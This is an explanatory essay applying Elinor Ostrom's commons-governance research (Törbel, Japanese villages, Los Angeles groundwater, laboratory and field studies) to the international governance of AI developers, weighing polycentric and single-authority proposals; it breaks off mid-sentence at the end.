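# Applying Elinor Ostrom's commons governance ideas to AI

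## Hardin's tragedy and Ostrom's answer

Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012) was an American political scientist who studied how people manage shared resources such as pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals. She found that users can often maintain these resources for generations through rules they write and enforce themselves. She received the 2009 Nobel Prize in Economics for this work, much of which answered the ecologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 argument that a shared resource is headed for ruin unless someone owns it or a government controls it. Writers on AI policy took up the dispute because the companies that build advanced AI look rather like the herders in Hardin's example, who overgraze a shared pasture. Each company keeps the profit from moving faster while everyone shares the danger, and no world government exists to restrain them all.

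### The pasture open to all

In "The Tragedy of the Commons", published in the journal *Science*, Hardin described a herder deciding whether to add one more animal to a pasture open to everyone. The herder keeps all the proceeds from the animal, which Hardin scored at nearly +1. The animal also eats grass that other animals need, but all the herders share that loss, so its owner bears only a fraction of −1. The herder therefore gains by adding the animal, and every other herder has the same incentive. Suppose ten herders use a pasture already so full that one more animal does damage worth one and a half animals. Its owner gains 1 and loses 0.15, while the other nine lose 1.35 between them, so the group is half an animal poorer.

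In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) traced Hardin's reasoning through an 1833 sketch by William Forster Lloyd back to Aristotle, and noted that the economist H. Scott Gordon had worked it out for fisheries in 1954. Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello (2019) point out in *Tragedy of the Commons after 50 Years* that Hardin wrote his essay mainly to argue for government limits on births, not to analyze grazing, and that this purpose was largely overlooked as economists came to cite him for the phrase "tragedy of the commons".

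Hardin offered two remedies. One was private property, since a pasture's sole owner gains from an extra animal but also bears all the damage. The other was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", meaning laws, taxes and penalties that people accept because they bind everyone else too. He had no faith in appeals to conscience because he thought people without one would out-breed those who held back. Ten years later he wrote, more harshly, that people in a crowded world must answer to "a coercive force outside their individual psyches", a Leviathan in Thomas Hobbes's sense of an all-powerful ruler.

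Scholars often restate the pasture as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would do better if both held back. In Ostrom's numerical example, two herders share a meadow that can feed a fixed number of animals. If each grazes half that number, each earns 10. If both graze as many as they like, both earn 0. If only one overgrazes, that herder earns 11 and the other loses 1. Overgrazing therefore always earns one unit more than restraint (11 against 10, or 0 against −1). If a government fines every overgrazer 2 units, overgrazing earns 9 where restraint earns 10, and −2 where restraint earns −1, so both herders hold back.

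That result assumes the government always knows who is cheating. Ostrom then supposed that the authority fines a cheat with probability *y* and mistakenly fines an honest herder with probability *x*. Against an honest neighbour, restraint now earns 10 − 2*x* on average and cheating earns 11 − 2*y*, so restraint is the better choice only if *y* − *x* is greater than one half. The same condition applies against a cheating neighbour. If an official judges both cheats and honest herders correctly 70 per cent of the time, the difference is only 0.4, so both herders go on cheating. Advocates of central control also tend to leave out the cost of running the agency.

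Ostrom objected more broadly to how policymakers used such models. In the prisoner's dilemma, the prisoners cannot change the game because the district attorney has locked them in separate cells, whereas herders can talk to each other, make a bargain and hire a guard. Someone who calls a real fishery a prisoner's dilemma has usually just assumed that its users cannot do these things.

### Sharing a resource and leaving it open

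Part of the trouble was vocabulary. In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson divided goods into private and public ones. A private good is excludable, meaning that its owner can keep others from it, and rivalrous, meaning that what one person uses another cannot. A public good is neither. James Buchanan added club goods, which are excludable but not rivalrous, in 1965. In 1977 Elinor Ostrom and her husband Vincent, also a political scientist, added the remaining combination, common-pool resources, which are rivalrous but hard to keep people from using. The Ostroms treated excludability and rivalry as matters of degree.

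| | One person's use leaves less for others | One person's use leaves as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard to keep people out** | Common-pool resource: a fishery | Public good: national defence |
| **Easy to keep people out** | Private good: a loaf of bread | Club or toll good: a theatre |

The two goods in the top row fail in different ways. People ruin a fishery by taking too much from it. Nobody uses up national defence by being protected by it, but people may free-ride, leaving others to pay for it, so that too little gets built.

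A good's place in the table does not determine who owns it. A fishery may belong to a state, a company, a village or nobody. In *Challenge of Common Pool Resources* (2008), Ostrom used the term open access only for a common-pool resource that anyone may enter and harvest. She agreed that users will probably overharvest such a resource and may destroy it, but objected that Hardin had described open access and called it a commons. According to Frischmann and colleagues, a commons is held by a definite community that can exclude outsiders and sets terms for its own members. Under open access, the resource has no owner or defined membership, and nobody has the right to exclude anyone. Hardin asked readers to imagine a pasture "open to all", but European villagers seldom ran their grazing land that way.

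This distinction changes the list of remedies. If sharing itself causes the ruin, only dividing the resource or putting it under an authority's control will help, but if the cause is a lack of rules, the users could supply some. *A diagnostic approach for going beyond panaceas* (Ostrom, 2007) lists the assumptions behind Hardin's pasture: there is no governance, individuals own the animals and can sell them for cash, there are enough users to do lasting harm, and each user decides alone with an eye to quick returns. Ostrom accepted Hardin's prediction as a special case that applies where all these assumptions hold. Her example was the roving fishing fleets that strip one stretch of coast of a valuable species and then move to the next, often because a new market has grown faster than local institutions could respond.

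### Eight principles and an Alpine village

To find out how users supply rules, Ostrom and her colleagues at Indiana University collected case studies from anthropologists, historians, engineers and others who had mostly never read each other. She hoped at first to find particular rules that went with success. The rules turned out to differ so much from place to place that she gave this up and looked for more general features of the institutions that had lasted. The youngest of those she examined in *Governing the Commons* was more than a hundred years old and the oldest more than a thousand. Her eight "design principles", in plain words, are these:

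1. Everyone knows what the resource includes and who may use it.
2. The rules on use suit local conditions, and they match what users must put in as work, materials or money.
3. Most people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Those who keep watch over the resource and its users are users themselves, or answer to them.
5. Penalties start small and grow with the seriousness or repetition of the offence (graduated sanctions).
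6. Users and officials can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home.
7. Outside governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Where the resource is part of a larger system, users organise in layers, with small bodies inside bigger ones.

Her opening case was Törbel, a village of about 600 people on a steep, dry slope in the Swiss canton of Valais. She took the facts from the American anthropologist Robert Netting, who arrived in 1970 and spent about a year and a half there over the following decade. Many other researchers have studied Törbel since, and one expert told Swissinfo it was "the over-researched village".

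The villagers of Törbel own their grain plots, gardens and hay meadows privately. They hold the high summer pastures in common, along with the forests, waste land, irrigation works and paths. On 1 February 1483 the residents signed articles that set up an association to regulate this shared land. A stranger who bought property in the village gained no right to the common pasture, and the residents kept the power to decide whom to admit. In 1517 they added the village's best-known rule, that no citizen could send more cows up the mountain than he could feed through the winter.

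Families fed their cows through the winter on hay, mostly from their own meadows, so a family's private land limited how much it could take from the shared land. Nobody could keep adding animals to the common pasture, as Hardin's herder does. The limit was rough, because it depended on the valley's hay and only indirectly on the state of the summer pasture, but it was very easy to check. Herdsmen looked after all the cows together, and someone had to count the animals as soon as they arrived, because each family's share of the summer's cheese depended on how many it sent. A local official fined anyone who went over the limit and kept half the fine. Families also owed work on the mountain, such as mending roads and rebuilding corrals after avalanches, usually in proportion to how many cows they had. All citizens voted on the village statutes, and the cattle owners met every year to discuss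 the rules and elect officials.

Ostrom describes a similar arrangement for how the villagers cut timber. The forester marks the trees that are ready to cut. Teams of households fell them, haul the logs, pile them into stacks of about equal size, and then draw lots for the stacks. Because no household knows which stack it will get, each has little reason to make the stacks uneven.

Törbel illustrates some of the principles better than others. The association sits within the village, the canton and the Swiss federation, all of which accept it as legitimate, so it satisfies the last two principles. But Ostrom's account of the village mentions "substantial" fines without giving a scale for them. Graduated sanctions are much clearer in the Japanese mountain villages she describes, drawing on Margaret McKean's work. There, mounted guards settled small offences by demanding cash or sake, fines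 rose steeply for worse ones, and the village could ultimately banish a member. Valencia is a better example of rapid justice. Its water court of elected irrigation officials has met on Thursdays for centuries outside a door of the cathedral, and it decides cases on the spot, without lawyers.

The fines in these places were mostly far smaller than the gain from cheating, so the high rate of obedience is hard to explain by fear alone. Ostrom's explanation was that each user promises to keep the rules, except in a dire emergency, as long as most of the others do. Users who have made this promise want to know whether their neighbours are keeping the rules, so they have their own reason to watch them. A small fine is enough for a first offence because it shows the offender, and everyone who hears of it, that cheats get caught. How much cheating such a system can survive depends on how much harm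 one violation does. In one Japanese village during the depression of the 1930s, nearly everybody stole wood and the inspectors kept quiet out of sympathy, but the forest survived because the thieves took only what they needed. In another village, during a severe drought, a single person who broke open a dike could have done grave harm to the rest, so all the adult men patrolled every night to guard the water against each other.

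These arrangements involve plenty of coercion, and the people subject to it had agreed to it. Törbel's fines fit Hardin's phrase about mutual coercion quite well. Ostrom rejected his later assumption that coercion had to come from outside.

Törbel also had conditions in its favour. Netting thought that common ownership suited land that yields little per hectare, yields it unreliably, gains little from improvement, and needs both a large area and a large group to be worth using. The villagers also kept their numbers down for centuries through late marriage, celibacy and emigration. Elsewhere in the Alps, farmers did overgraze some pastures, sometimes because several villages used the same mountain with no common rules covering them all. Ostrom called her list "still quite speculative" and declined to say that any principle was necessary for success. The Ostrom Workshop's *Ostrom Design Principles*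 page now describes the principles as "best practices". Other researchers have since tested them on many more cases.

### Polycentric governance and the place of the state

Ostrom's other major idea, polycentricity, is older than her work on villages and came from the study of cities. Around 1960 many reformers thought American metropolitan areas were badly run because dozens of towns, counties and special districts overlapped, and they wanted to merge those in each area into one government. In 1961 Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren replied that such an area might be "polycentric", meaning that it had many formally independent centres of decision, and that these could still work together well. They treated whether the centres form a system as a question of fact, which depends on whether they take account of one another by competing, signing contracts, cooperating, or turning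 to a central body to settle conflicts.

Elinor Ostrom came to the idea of polycentric governance through her doctoral research on a groundwater basin under part of Los Angeles, where companies and towns were pumping so much water that the sea had begun to seep in. In the 1970s she and her colleagues tested the reformers' case for large, centralised police departments in Indianapolis, Chicago, St Louis and other cities. They found none that did better than smaller departments serving similar neighbourhoods. Size did help with some services, and the most efficient areas had many local patrol forces but only a few crime laboratories and radio systems. The practical argument for polycentric governance is that different parts of one job may work best at different scales.

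The Los Angeles basins also show how much Ostrom's kind of self-government relies on the state. California law had encouraged a pumping race, because nobody knew in advance who held the better right to the water, and heavy, continuous use could create a right. The pumpers ended the race by negotiating shares among themselves, but they did so partly through lawsuits, and courts made the settlements binding. They also used state law to set up public water districts. Under the seventh principle, governments should likewise respect local rules, which involves a good deal more than staying away.

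Ostrom showed that communities can manage a commons successfully, but admirers sometimes credit her with the stronger view that they manage best when left alone. The Nobel Prize announcement may have contributed to this by praising her for showing that local people can succeed "without any regulation by central authorities or privatization". She spent a chapter of *Governing the Commons* on cases where communities had failed or were close to it, including fisheries in Turkey, Sri Lanka and Nova Scotia. In *Reformulating the Commons* (2000), she repeated that many self-governing communities had done very well over long periods while others took no action as their forests and fishing grounds declined. In *Institutions and the Environment* (2008), she counted successes and failures for private, government and community ownership, and advised theorists to stop recommending any of them as the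 best general solution.

Ostrom called such recommendations "panaceas", and community management could become one as easily as the others. She agreed with the ecologist Fikret Berkes and his colleagues that no single approach would stop the roving fleets, and that governing them would take institutions at every level from the harbour to the international treaty, rather than fishing villages alone.

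## Theoretical arguments: what is shared, and who should govern it

### Society's capacity to absorb AI

Anyone who wants to govern AI the way Törbel governed its pasture first has to identify the shared resource. In *AI is a "tragedy of the commons"*, a July 2023 Vox article, the journalist Sigal Samuel proposed that it is society's capacity to absorb the impacts of AI "without tipping into disaster". She compared this capacity to the atmosphere's, which can absorb only so much greenhouse gas before the climate becomes dangerous. Any one company can argue that holding back is pointless because OpenAI, Google or Baidu would go ahead anyway, but if they all reason this way, they use up the capacity together.

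Samuel offered this picture to replace the "arms race". She argued that AI has no single finish line, because it is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and that rivals can adopt one laboratory's safety improvements. A later article in Lawfare adds that knowledge leaks, so a leader who speeds up may speed up its rivals too. These points are much weaker if the first developer of a vastly superhuman system could use it to dominate everyone else, since there would then be a finish line. The research group AI Impacts (2016) had described this possibility earlier.

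The capacity behaves like a common-pool resource for some harms. Software maintainers can repair only so many flaws in a month, so each new AI model that finds flaws for attackers leaves maintainers less time to deal with the next model. But nobody has a unit for measuring this capacity, whereas the villagers of Törbel could count cows. The idea of gradual depletion also doesn't fit every danger, because a single model that helped someone make a deadly pathogen could do its damage however much capacity was left. Since no defined group controls the capacity or limits its use, Ostrom would have called it open access.

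*Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023), from the United Nations University, comes close to Samuel in warning of a tragedy of the commons that threatens humanity's capacity to adapt, but its remedy is for the UN to build norms and consensus. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead treats training data, computing power and the trained models themselves as the commons, so it is concerned more with who gets to use AI than with how to contain its dangers.

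Samuel matched three existing proposals to Ostrom's principles. She linked the first, tracking the chips that developers use to train AI, to the fourth principle, on monitoring. She cited Avital Balwit's version, which would require anyone using large numbers of advanced chips to prove that their models met safety standards. The match is fairly good because chips are easier to count than dangerous abilities, much as cows were easier to count than blades of grass. But the count is only a rough guide, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make verification much harder. Samuel's summary of the principle also leaves out who does the monitoring. Ostrom's monitors were users or answered to users, while chip inspectors would presumably answer to a government.

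Samuel's second match, between legal liability and graduated sanctions, is weaker. Courts impose liability, usually after someone outside the industry has been harmed and sued, and they set damages largely by the size of the harm. The Japanese guards Ostrom described punished small offences under the villagers' own rules, long before the forest was in danger. A developer that caused a catastrophe might also owe far more than it owned, so the threat of damages stops growing for the largest harms, where deterrence matters most. In Ostrom's Los Angeles case, courts made the water pumpers' own settlement binding. Liability would come closer to graduated sanctions, her fifth principle, if developers agreed on safety terms and courts enforced them.

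Samuel illustrated the eighth principle, organising in layers, with calls for international coordination like that on nuclear non-proliferation. A treaty could supply the top layer, but the principle applies equally to the smaller bodies beneath it. Samuel acknowledged that people were not yet applying all of Ostrom's principles to AI. But she was too quick to say that calling AI a tragedy of the commons should make readers optimistic, since many of Ostrom's own cases failed.

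### Safety as something people must supply

The problem may be that too few people pay for AI safety, rather than that a shared resource is overused. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, March 2025) considers this possibility. A company that invests in safety bears the cost itself but cannot keep all the benefit, because protection from an uncontrolled AI system extends to its rivals and to other countries. Companies and governments may therefore leave the expense to each other. The paper builds on the work of the economists Paul Samuelson and Mancur Olson and does not mention Ostrom.

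The same act can often count as both depleting a shared resource and failing to contribute to a public good. A company that skips a safety test uses up some of society's capacity to cope and also fails to supply its share of safety. The choice of description affects the remedy. Fishers gain by keeping newcomers out of their fishery. With a public good, newcomers take nothing from anyone and can help provide it, so a club of careful developers has little reason to keep others out, and those who stay out may endanger it.

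Blomquist and colleagues see three difficulties in treating AI safety as a global public good. First, if safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and states that could do most about it may escape blame more easily. Second, safety work is hard to separate from work that makes AI more capable. For example, better methods for seeing how a model works may help both its overseers and people who want to build something riskier, so a government may not want its rivals to have them. Third, there is the question of fairness to poorer countries, which fear that safety requirements will slow their development, as they feared emissions limits would in climate negotiations.

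They also sort parts of AI safety by how the world would have to supply them. AI Impacts applied a similar scheme in 2016, taken from the economist Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*. That scheme includes an additional type, mutual restraint. The table combines the two schemes and gives Barrett's view of enforcement.

| Type of public good | What sets its level | Example in AI | Is enforcement hard? |
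|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate effort | All contributions added together | Common standards for assessing safety | Yes |
| Weakest link | The least careful contributor | Basic monitoring wherever anyone develops AI | Yes, unless countries need only coordinate |
| Single best shot | The most successful attempt | A breakthrough in proving that a system will behave as intended | Not normally |
| Mutual restraint | Everyone refraining from something | Governments not racing to build superintelligence | Yes |

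A research breakthrough may need only one determined funder, as long as others can use the result. Restraint is much harder to arrange, and most of the dispute over who should govern AI is about restraint and weak links.

### Five developers in a race

Suppose five developers can each race or hold back. Racing earns a developer 10 and causes harm of 20, split equally among all five, so each bears 4. A developer that races alone ends with 10 − 4 = 6, while the other four each lose 4. If all five race, each earns 10 and bears 5 × 4 = 20, ending with −10. If all hold back, each gets 0. A developer gains 6 by racing whatever the others do, so all five race and end up worse off than if none had. The textbook section *Social Impact* uses a game of the same form, in which 100 people choose whether to drive or walk.

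If an authority catches each racer with probability *p* and fines it an amount *F*, racing costs an extra *pF* on average. A developer that cares only about its average payoff will then hold back only if *pF* is greater than 6. An authority that catches half of all racers needs a fine above 12, and one that catches a tenth needs a fine above 60, which is six times what racing earns. If the authority also fines developers that hold back, with probability *q*, the condition becomes (*p* − *q*)*F* > 6, which is the correction Ostrom made to the herders' game.

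This calculation is the same whether a club of developers or a government collects the fine. The club might catch more cheats, because its members understand the technology and hire each other's engineers. But its harshest penalty is probably expulsion, which means little to a company that expects to win without the others. A government can impose a very large fine or close a laboratory, though it may struggle to learn what happens inside one.

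The developers might hold back without fines if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each promises to hold back as long as the others do, and to race in every later round once anyone cheats. A developer that cheats then gains 6 once and loses 10 in every later round, which leaves it worse off if it values each round at more than three-eighths of the one before. Ostrom thought the villagers she studied made each other roughly this kind of promise. The promise does little to deter cheating if developers can race in secret. It also fails if one round of racing could end in catastrophe or in lasting dominance for the winner, because there might be no later round in which to punish anyone.

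The example also assumes, unrealistically, that the developers bear all the harm. Suppose three-quarters of it falls on the public. Each racer now does only 1 unit of harm to each developer, so when all five race, each finishes with 10 − 5 = 5, while the public loses 75. The five would have no reason to agree to hold back, however well they could watch and punish each other, because they do better when everybody races. The same is true whenever more than half the harm falls on outsiders. Törbel's villagers were protecting a pasture they needed themselves. Developers who made rules only for each other would have much less reason to protect everyone else, so the public needs some power over the rules, whether through governments or in some other way.

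### When one failure is enough

In that example each racer adds to the damage. Other dangers depend on the least careful developer, who might release a catastrophic system or let thieves copy one even if all the others behaved perfectly. Safety from these dangers is a weakest-link good. If each of five developers has a 95 per cent chance of complying in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that all five comply is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. With ten developers it is 60 per cent. If the risk is also independent from year to year, five developers have less than an even chance of going three years without a breach. For a 95 per cent chance that all five comply in a single year, each would need about a 99 per cent chance of complying.

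The assumption of independence matters because developers under the same commercial pressure may well comply together or cheat together. That would bring the chance of full compliance closer to 95 per cent but make a breach more likely to involve several of them. Many breaches would also do little damage. The gradual strain that Samuel describes is more like the wood theft in Ostrom's Japanese village, and a community can tolerate that much disobedience. A system that could cause a catastrophe on its own is more like the dike in the drought, which the villagers themselves protected, but only by patrolling every night.

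### The case for many authorities

Shackelford and Dockery (2019), in *Governing AI*, applied polycentric governance to AI before the current generation of chatbots. Scott Shackelford is affiliated with the Ostrom Workshop at Indiana University. They noted that regulators at every level were considering rules for AI with little sense of how their efforts could reinforce each other. They proposed "nested governance", particularly among the United States, the European Union and China.

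Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, reached a similar position without mentioning Ostrom. They called attempts to consolidate international AI governance premature and preferred a "network of networks". They argued that AI changes quickly and in ways its developers fail to predict, and that no single body will be able to keep up. Small groups of like-minded governments can act sooner, and others can adopt what works. In 2016, for example, Japan proposed a study of AI to the G7, a group of rich democracies. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a larger group of mostly rich countries, developed this work into a set of principles in 2019, which 44 countries came to adopt. Some bodies will duplicate each other's work, but Kerry and colleagues considered this an advantage because it lets governments compare different attempts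 and protects against the failure of any one of them. They cited the internet, which has no central governing body, as evidence that self-organised governance can last internationally. They also saw it as a warning, because engineers had to add much of its security and privacy protection afterwards.

Overlapping oversight can help even with weak links. If an inspector who catches and stops four out of five breaches oversees the five developers in the last example, the chance of avoiding an unstopped breach rises from 77 to 95 per cent. A second such inspector, working independently, raises it to 99 per cent, but only if every developer has to satisfy both. If developers can choose their inspector, and each picks one that will miss its breach whenever at least one of the two would, adding the second inspector lowers the chance from 95 to 91 per cent.

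The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls this danger by its usual name, "forum shopping". It expects many overlapping institutions to govern AI, with no hierarchy among them. It argues that they can divide up the work, vary their membership by subject and make progress before countries can agree on a treaty. But it warns of gaps and incoherence, and of rival states setting up bodies to undermine existing ones. Kerry and colleagues likewise accept that differing national rules can produce a race to the bottom, and they want governments to align their rules and recognise each other's safety work. That would help where governments broadly want the same thing, but it would do much less to stop a developer or state that is determined to go ahead. This limitation is the best objection to the case for many authorities.

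A citation of Ostrom is a poor guide to what a writer recommends. Gasser, in *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field*, cites her to describe AI governance as it already is, with many centres and no final authority, and offers no policy recommendations. *Polycentric Governance of Sentient Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) explicitly takes its framework from her, but it proposes that the state license developers and that state-paid experts have final approval over commercial releases. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, derive a polycentric design from the separation of powers and federalism. They limit their argument to liberal democracies with market economies, so it does not cover how those countries should deal with China.

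### The case for one binding authority

In spring 2023 three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed a body for superintelligence modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, soon supported the idea. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes much further. Its draft treaty would require each party to refrain from developing superintelligence, stop anyone within its borders from doing so, and ban work that materially advances towards it. The paper contrasts this with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which contains a threat that already exists. The proposed agreement aims to stop superintelligence from existing at all, even by accident, so its success depends on whichever country does least to prevent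 it.

In *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem* (2023), the philosopher Tim Juvshik argued that AI needs binding rules because companies have an incentive to free-ride. Thousands of researchers and technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, but the letter could not be enforced. A company that paused would lose ground to those that did not, and they would still benefit from its caution. Juvshik therefore wanted regulation backed by heavy fines, the power to shut down experiments and, in extreme cases, criminal charges. He added that one country's law would not be enough, because companies elsewhere could carry on. He cited the Paris Agreement on climate change, which the UN has no power to enforce, as a warning.

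Ostrom would have agreed with much of this, since the villages she studied relied on guards and fines as well as goodwill. Free-riding shows that someone must be able to impose penalties, but not that it must be a government. A better argument for public authority is that most of the harm may fall on people outside the industry. In that case, developers might choose the wrong rules even if they all followed them.

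One objection to a world treaty is that governments can free-ride too. No world government can make them sign, as AI Impacts noted in 2016, and a state may hope to gain from everyone else's restraint. The draft agreement on superintelligence would put pressure on states that stay out. Parties would have to assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" to prevent development in those states, and only parties could own or operate chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. This pressure makes staying out less attractive, but applying it to a nuclear-armed state could itself be dangerous. A single authority's mistakes would also affect every country at once. If it missed a secret project, there might be no other body to notice.

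Even so, a treaty does not have to centralize all the work. The draft sets a single rule but leaves each party to enforce it in its own territory. According to a summary by the company OwnYourAI, *In search of a global governance mechanism for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) uses research on common-pool resources to recommend several levels of governance with strong enforcement. Under either approach, the hardest step is getting the United States and China to agree. Kerry and colleagues, who doubt central bodies, say that no broad consensus on military AI is possible until those two countries do so.

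## What field studies and experiments show about self-governance

### Talk and fines in the laboratory

The game with five developers is based on the assumption that people cheat whenever cheating pays. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner tested that assumption with real money in *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992). The title is a response to Hobbes, who thought agreements were worthless unless somebody could enforce them.

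In the standard version of their game, eight people sat at computer terminals and received 10 or 25 tokens each round. A token in a private market earned a safe 5 cents. A second market stood for a shared fishery, where each token earned less as the group put more in. If the group put in *X* tokens in total, it gained 18*X* − 0.25*X*² cents over what the private market would have paid, and the players shared this gain in proportion to their tokens. The gain peaked at 324 cents, or 40.5 each, when the group put in 36 tokens, and fell to zero at 72. But if the other seven players put in 8 tokens each, the eighth also did best by putting in 8. Eight people who reasoned this way would put in 64 tokens and gain only 16 cents each, about 40 per cent of the maximum.

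Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, brought together the results of these and related sessions:

| What the players could do | Tokens each | Share of the best possible yield |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 10 | 37% |
| Neither talk nor fine | 25 | −3% |
| Talk before every round | 10 | Nearly 100% |
| Talk before every round | 25 | 62% |
| Fine each other without talking | 25 | 39%, but the cost of fining wiped out the improvement |
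| Talk once, then fine each other | 25 | 85%, or 69% after the cost of fining |
| Meet to write their own rules, and agree | 25 | 93% |
| Meet to write their own rules, and fail to agree | 25 | 56% |

Without talk, the players did about as badly as the theory predicted, and those with 25 tokens each would have earned slightly more by leaving the fishery alone. The theory also predicted that talk would change nothing, because nobody could enforce a promise and each player's choices stayed secret. Yet players with 10 tokens broke their agreements only 5 per cent of the time. When the group's total showed that somebody had cheated, the others scolded the unknown culprit ("some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon"), and the scolding often worked. With 25 tokens each player could take much more, and cheating rose to 13 per cent.

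Fines alone did little good. Players paid between 5 and 20 cents to take between 10 and 80 cents from another player, usually a heavy user. But some who had been fined retaliated against light users, whom they suspected of fining them. Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, also found that letting players punish each other raised neither cooperation nor yield, whereas non-binding agreements helped. In a 2010 experiment that Ostrom worked on, players steered figures around a screen to collect tokens. Arizona State University announced it under the headline *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010).

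These results count against Hobbes, but less heavily than the table suggests. Only six groups had the chance to write their own rules. The four that agreed may have been more cooperative to begin with than the two that did not, so the gap between 93 and 56 per cent does not measure the effect of the rules alone. The experimenters' computer also reported the group's total accurately after every round and collected every fine, and no player could refuse to pay. Real users have to set up such monitoring and enforcement themselves or rely on a state to provide them.

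### Testing the eight principles

A laboratory session lasts an afternoon, so it cannot show whether rules keep working for years. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) examined 91 studies published after *Governing the Commons*. It took 77 cases from the more detailed studies and recorded, where possible, whether each of Ostrom's principles was present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully. It split three of the eight principles in two, which gave eleven features to test.

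| Feature | Successes that had it | Failures that had it | Cases for the theory per case against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 | 11.7 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 | 10.0 |
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 | 5.3 |
| Rules that suit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 | 5.0 |
| Monitors exist | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 | 3.8 |
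| Cheap, quick settlement of disputes | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 | 3.2 |
| Users can help change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 | 2.8 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 | 2.3 |
| Clear limits to the resource itself | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 | 2.2 |
| Outside governments accept the users' rules | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 | 2.2 |
| Organisation in layers | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 | 2.0 |

Every feature was more common among the successes. More than a third of the failures had monitors, but only one failure in nine had monitors who answered to the users. Cox and colleagues describe two forests in Nepal as an example. In one, the villagers hired and supervised the guards. In the other, the local authorities paid the guards, the villagers had no part in supervising them, and people were cutting too much wood by the end of the study.

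Of Ostrom's principles, organisation in layers is the closest to what many writers on AI recommend, but it had the weakest support in the review. Nearly two-thirds of the failed cases were also organised in layers. Layers may matter more for large resources than for the mostly local ones in this sample, but the review gives little reason to expect much from layers alone.

Cox and colleagues left five of the principles unchanged and split each of the other three in two. They separated the boundaries on who may use a resource from the boundaries of the resource itself, and the fit between rules and local conditions from the fit between users' benefits and contributions. They also broadened "local conditions" to include social customs as well as ecology. They divided monitoring into watching the users and watching the resource, since a community can catch everyone who breaks the rules and still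 deplete the resource if its harvest limits are too high.

Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, re-examined 69 of these cases to see which combinations of features went with success. Their test of success was stricter, excluding communities with serious conflict as well as those whose resource had deteriorated. Successful cases had 8.7 of the eleven features on average, and unsuccessful ones 4.3. They concluded that the presence or absence of any single feature is a poor guide to success. Rules that suit local conditions and benefits in proportion to contributions mattered for every kind of resource. Clear limits on membership mattered more for mobile resources such as tuna, and monitoring mattered more for stationary ones such as forests. The evidence for particular combinations is weak, because only 27 of the 69 cases had complete records.

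Successes are also more likely to be studied than failures. Ostrom picked institutions that had lasted, and a village that never organised leaves few documents. Suppose 100 communities adopt a given rule, half of them fail, and scholars write up every success but only one failure in five. The literature will contain 50 successes and 10 failures, and the rule will seem to work 83 per cent of the time. If scholars neglect failures without the rule to the same degree, the comparison between communities with and without it still holds. So the review is better evidence of which features go with success than of how often a group that adopts them will succeed. Anyone planning rules for AI needs to know both.

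Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Cox and colleagues cite a study of 95 community forests in India in which forests with guards were in worse condition than those without, apparently because villagers hired guards once a forest was in trouble. They also cite the critics Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor, who argued that Ostrom's successful groups were above all communities "of mutually vulnerable actors", and that this enabled them to follow the principles at all. If so, companies that copied the rules without being similarly exposed to each other would benefit less.

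### Groundwater and the courts

Ostrom's groundwater cases show in more detail what help users can get from a state. In 1937 the city of Pasadena sued the city of Alhambra and about thirty other pumpers over the Raymond Basin, near Los Angeles. The court asked a state agency to establish the facts. The agency found that the basin could safely yield 21,900 acre-feet a year (an acre-foot covers an acre to a depth of one foot), while the pumpers were taking about 29,400. The pumpers agreed to cut back in proportion to what each had been using, rather than keep fighting over whose right was older. One company refused, so the judge imposed the same terms on it, and California's Supreme Court upheld his decision in 1949. The state agency became the "watermaster", measuring everyone's pumping and reporting it to all of them.

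The pumpers wrote the central rule themselves, while the state supplied reliable information, a way to bind the company that refused, and a monitor that none of the pumpers controlled. In the West Basin, nearer the coast, several hundred pumpers had to agree, and nobody wanted to cut back first. They drafted an interim agreement that would take effect only when the holders of 80 per cent of the water rights had signed, so signing early carried little risk.

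Courts and helpful laws were not always enough. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom counted the Mojave Desert as a failure, although its pumpers were subject to the same state laws. Their water agency covered a huge area with several separate basins, whose users had little in common.

AI developers within one country could copy much of the Raymond Basin settlement by agreeing on limits, having a public agency check the facts, and asking the government to impose them on any company that refused. Unlike the pumpers, however, a developer in another country could ignore their agreement.

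### From villages to the planet

Researchers disagree about how far lessons from villages apply to nations. Michael McGinnis and Ostrom argued in *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* that the underlying problem has the same logical form at both levels, so similar principles should work. Dietz, Ostrom and Stern, in *The Struggle to Govern the Commons*, a review first published in 2003, were more guarded. They wrote that people govern a commons more easily when:

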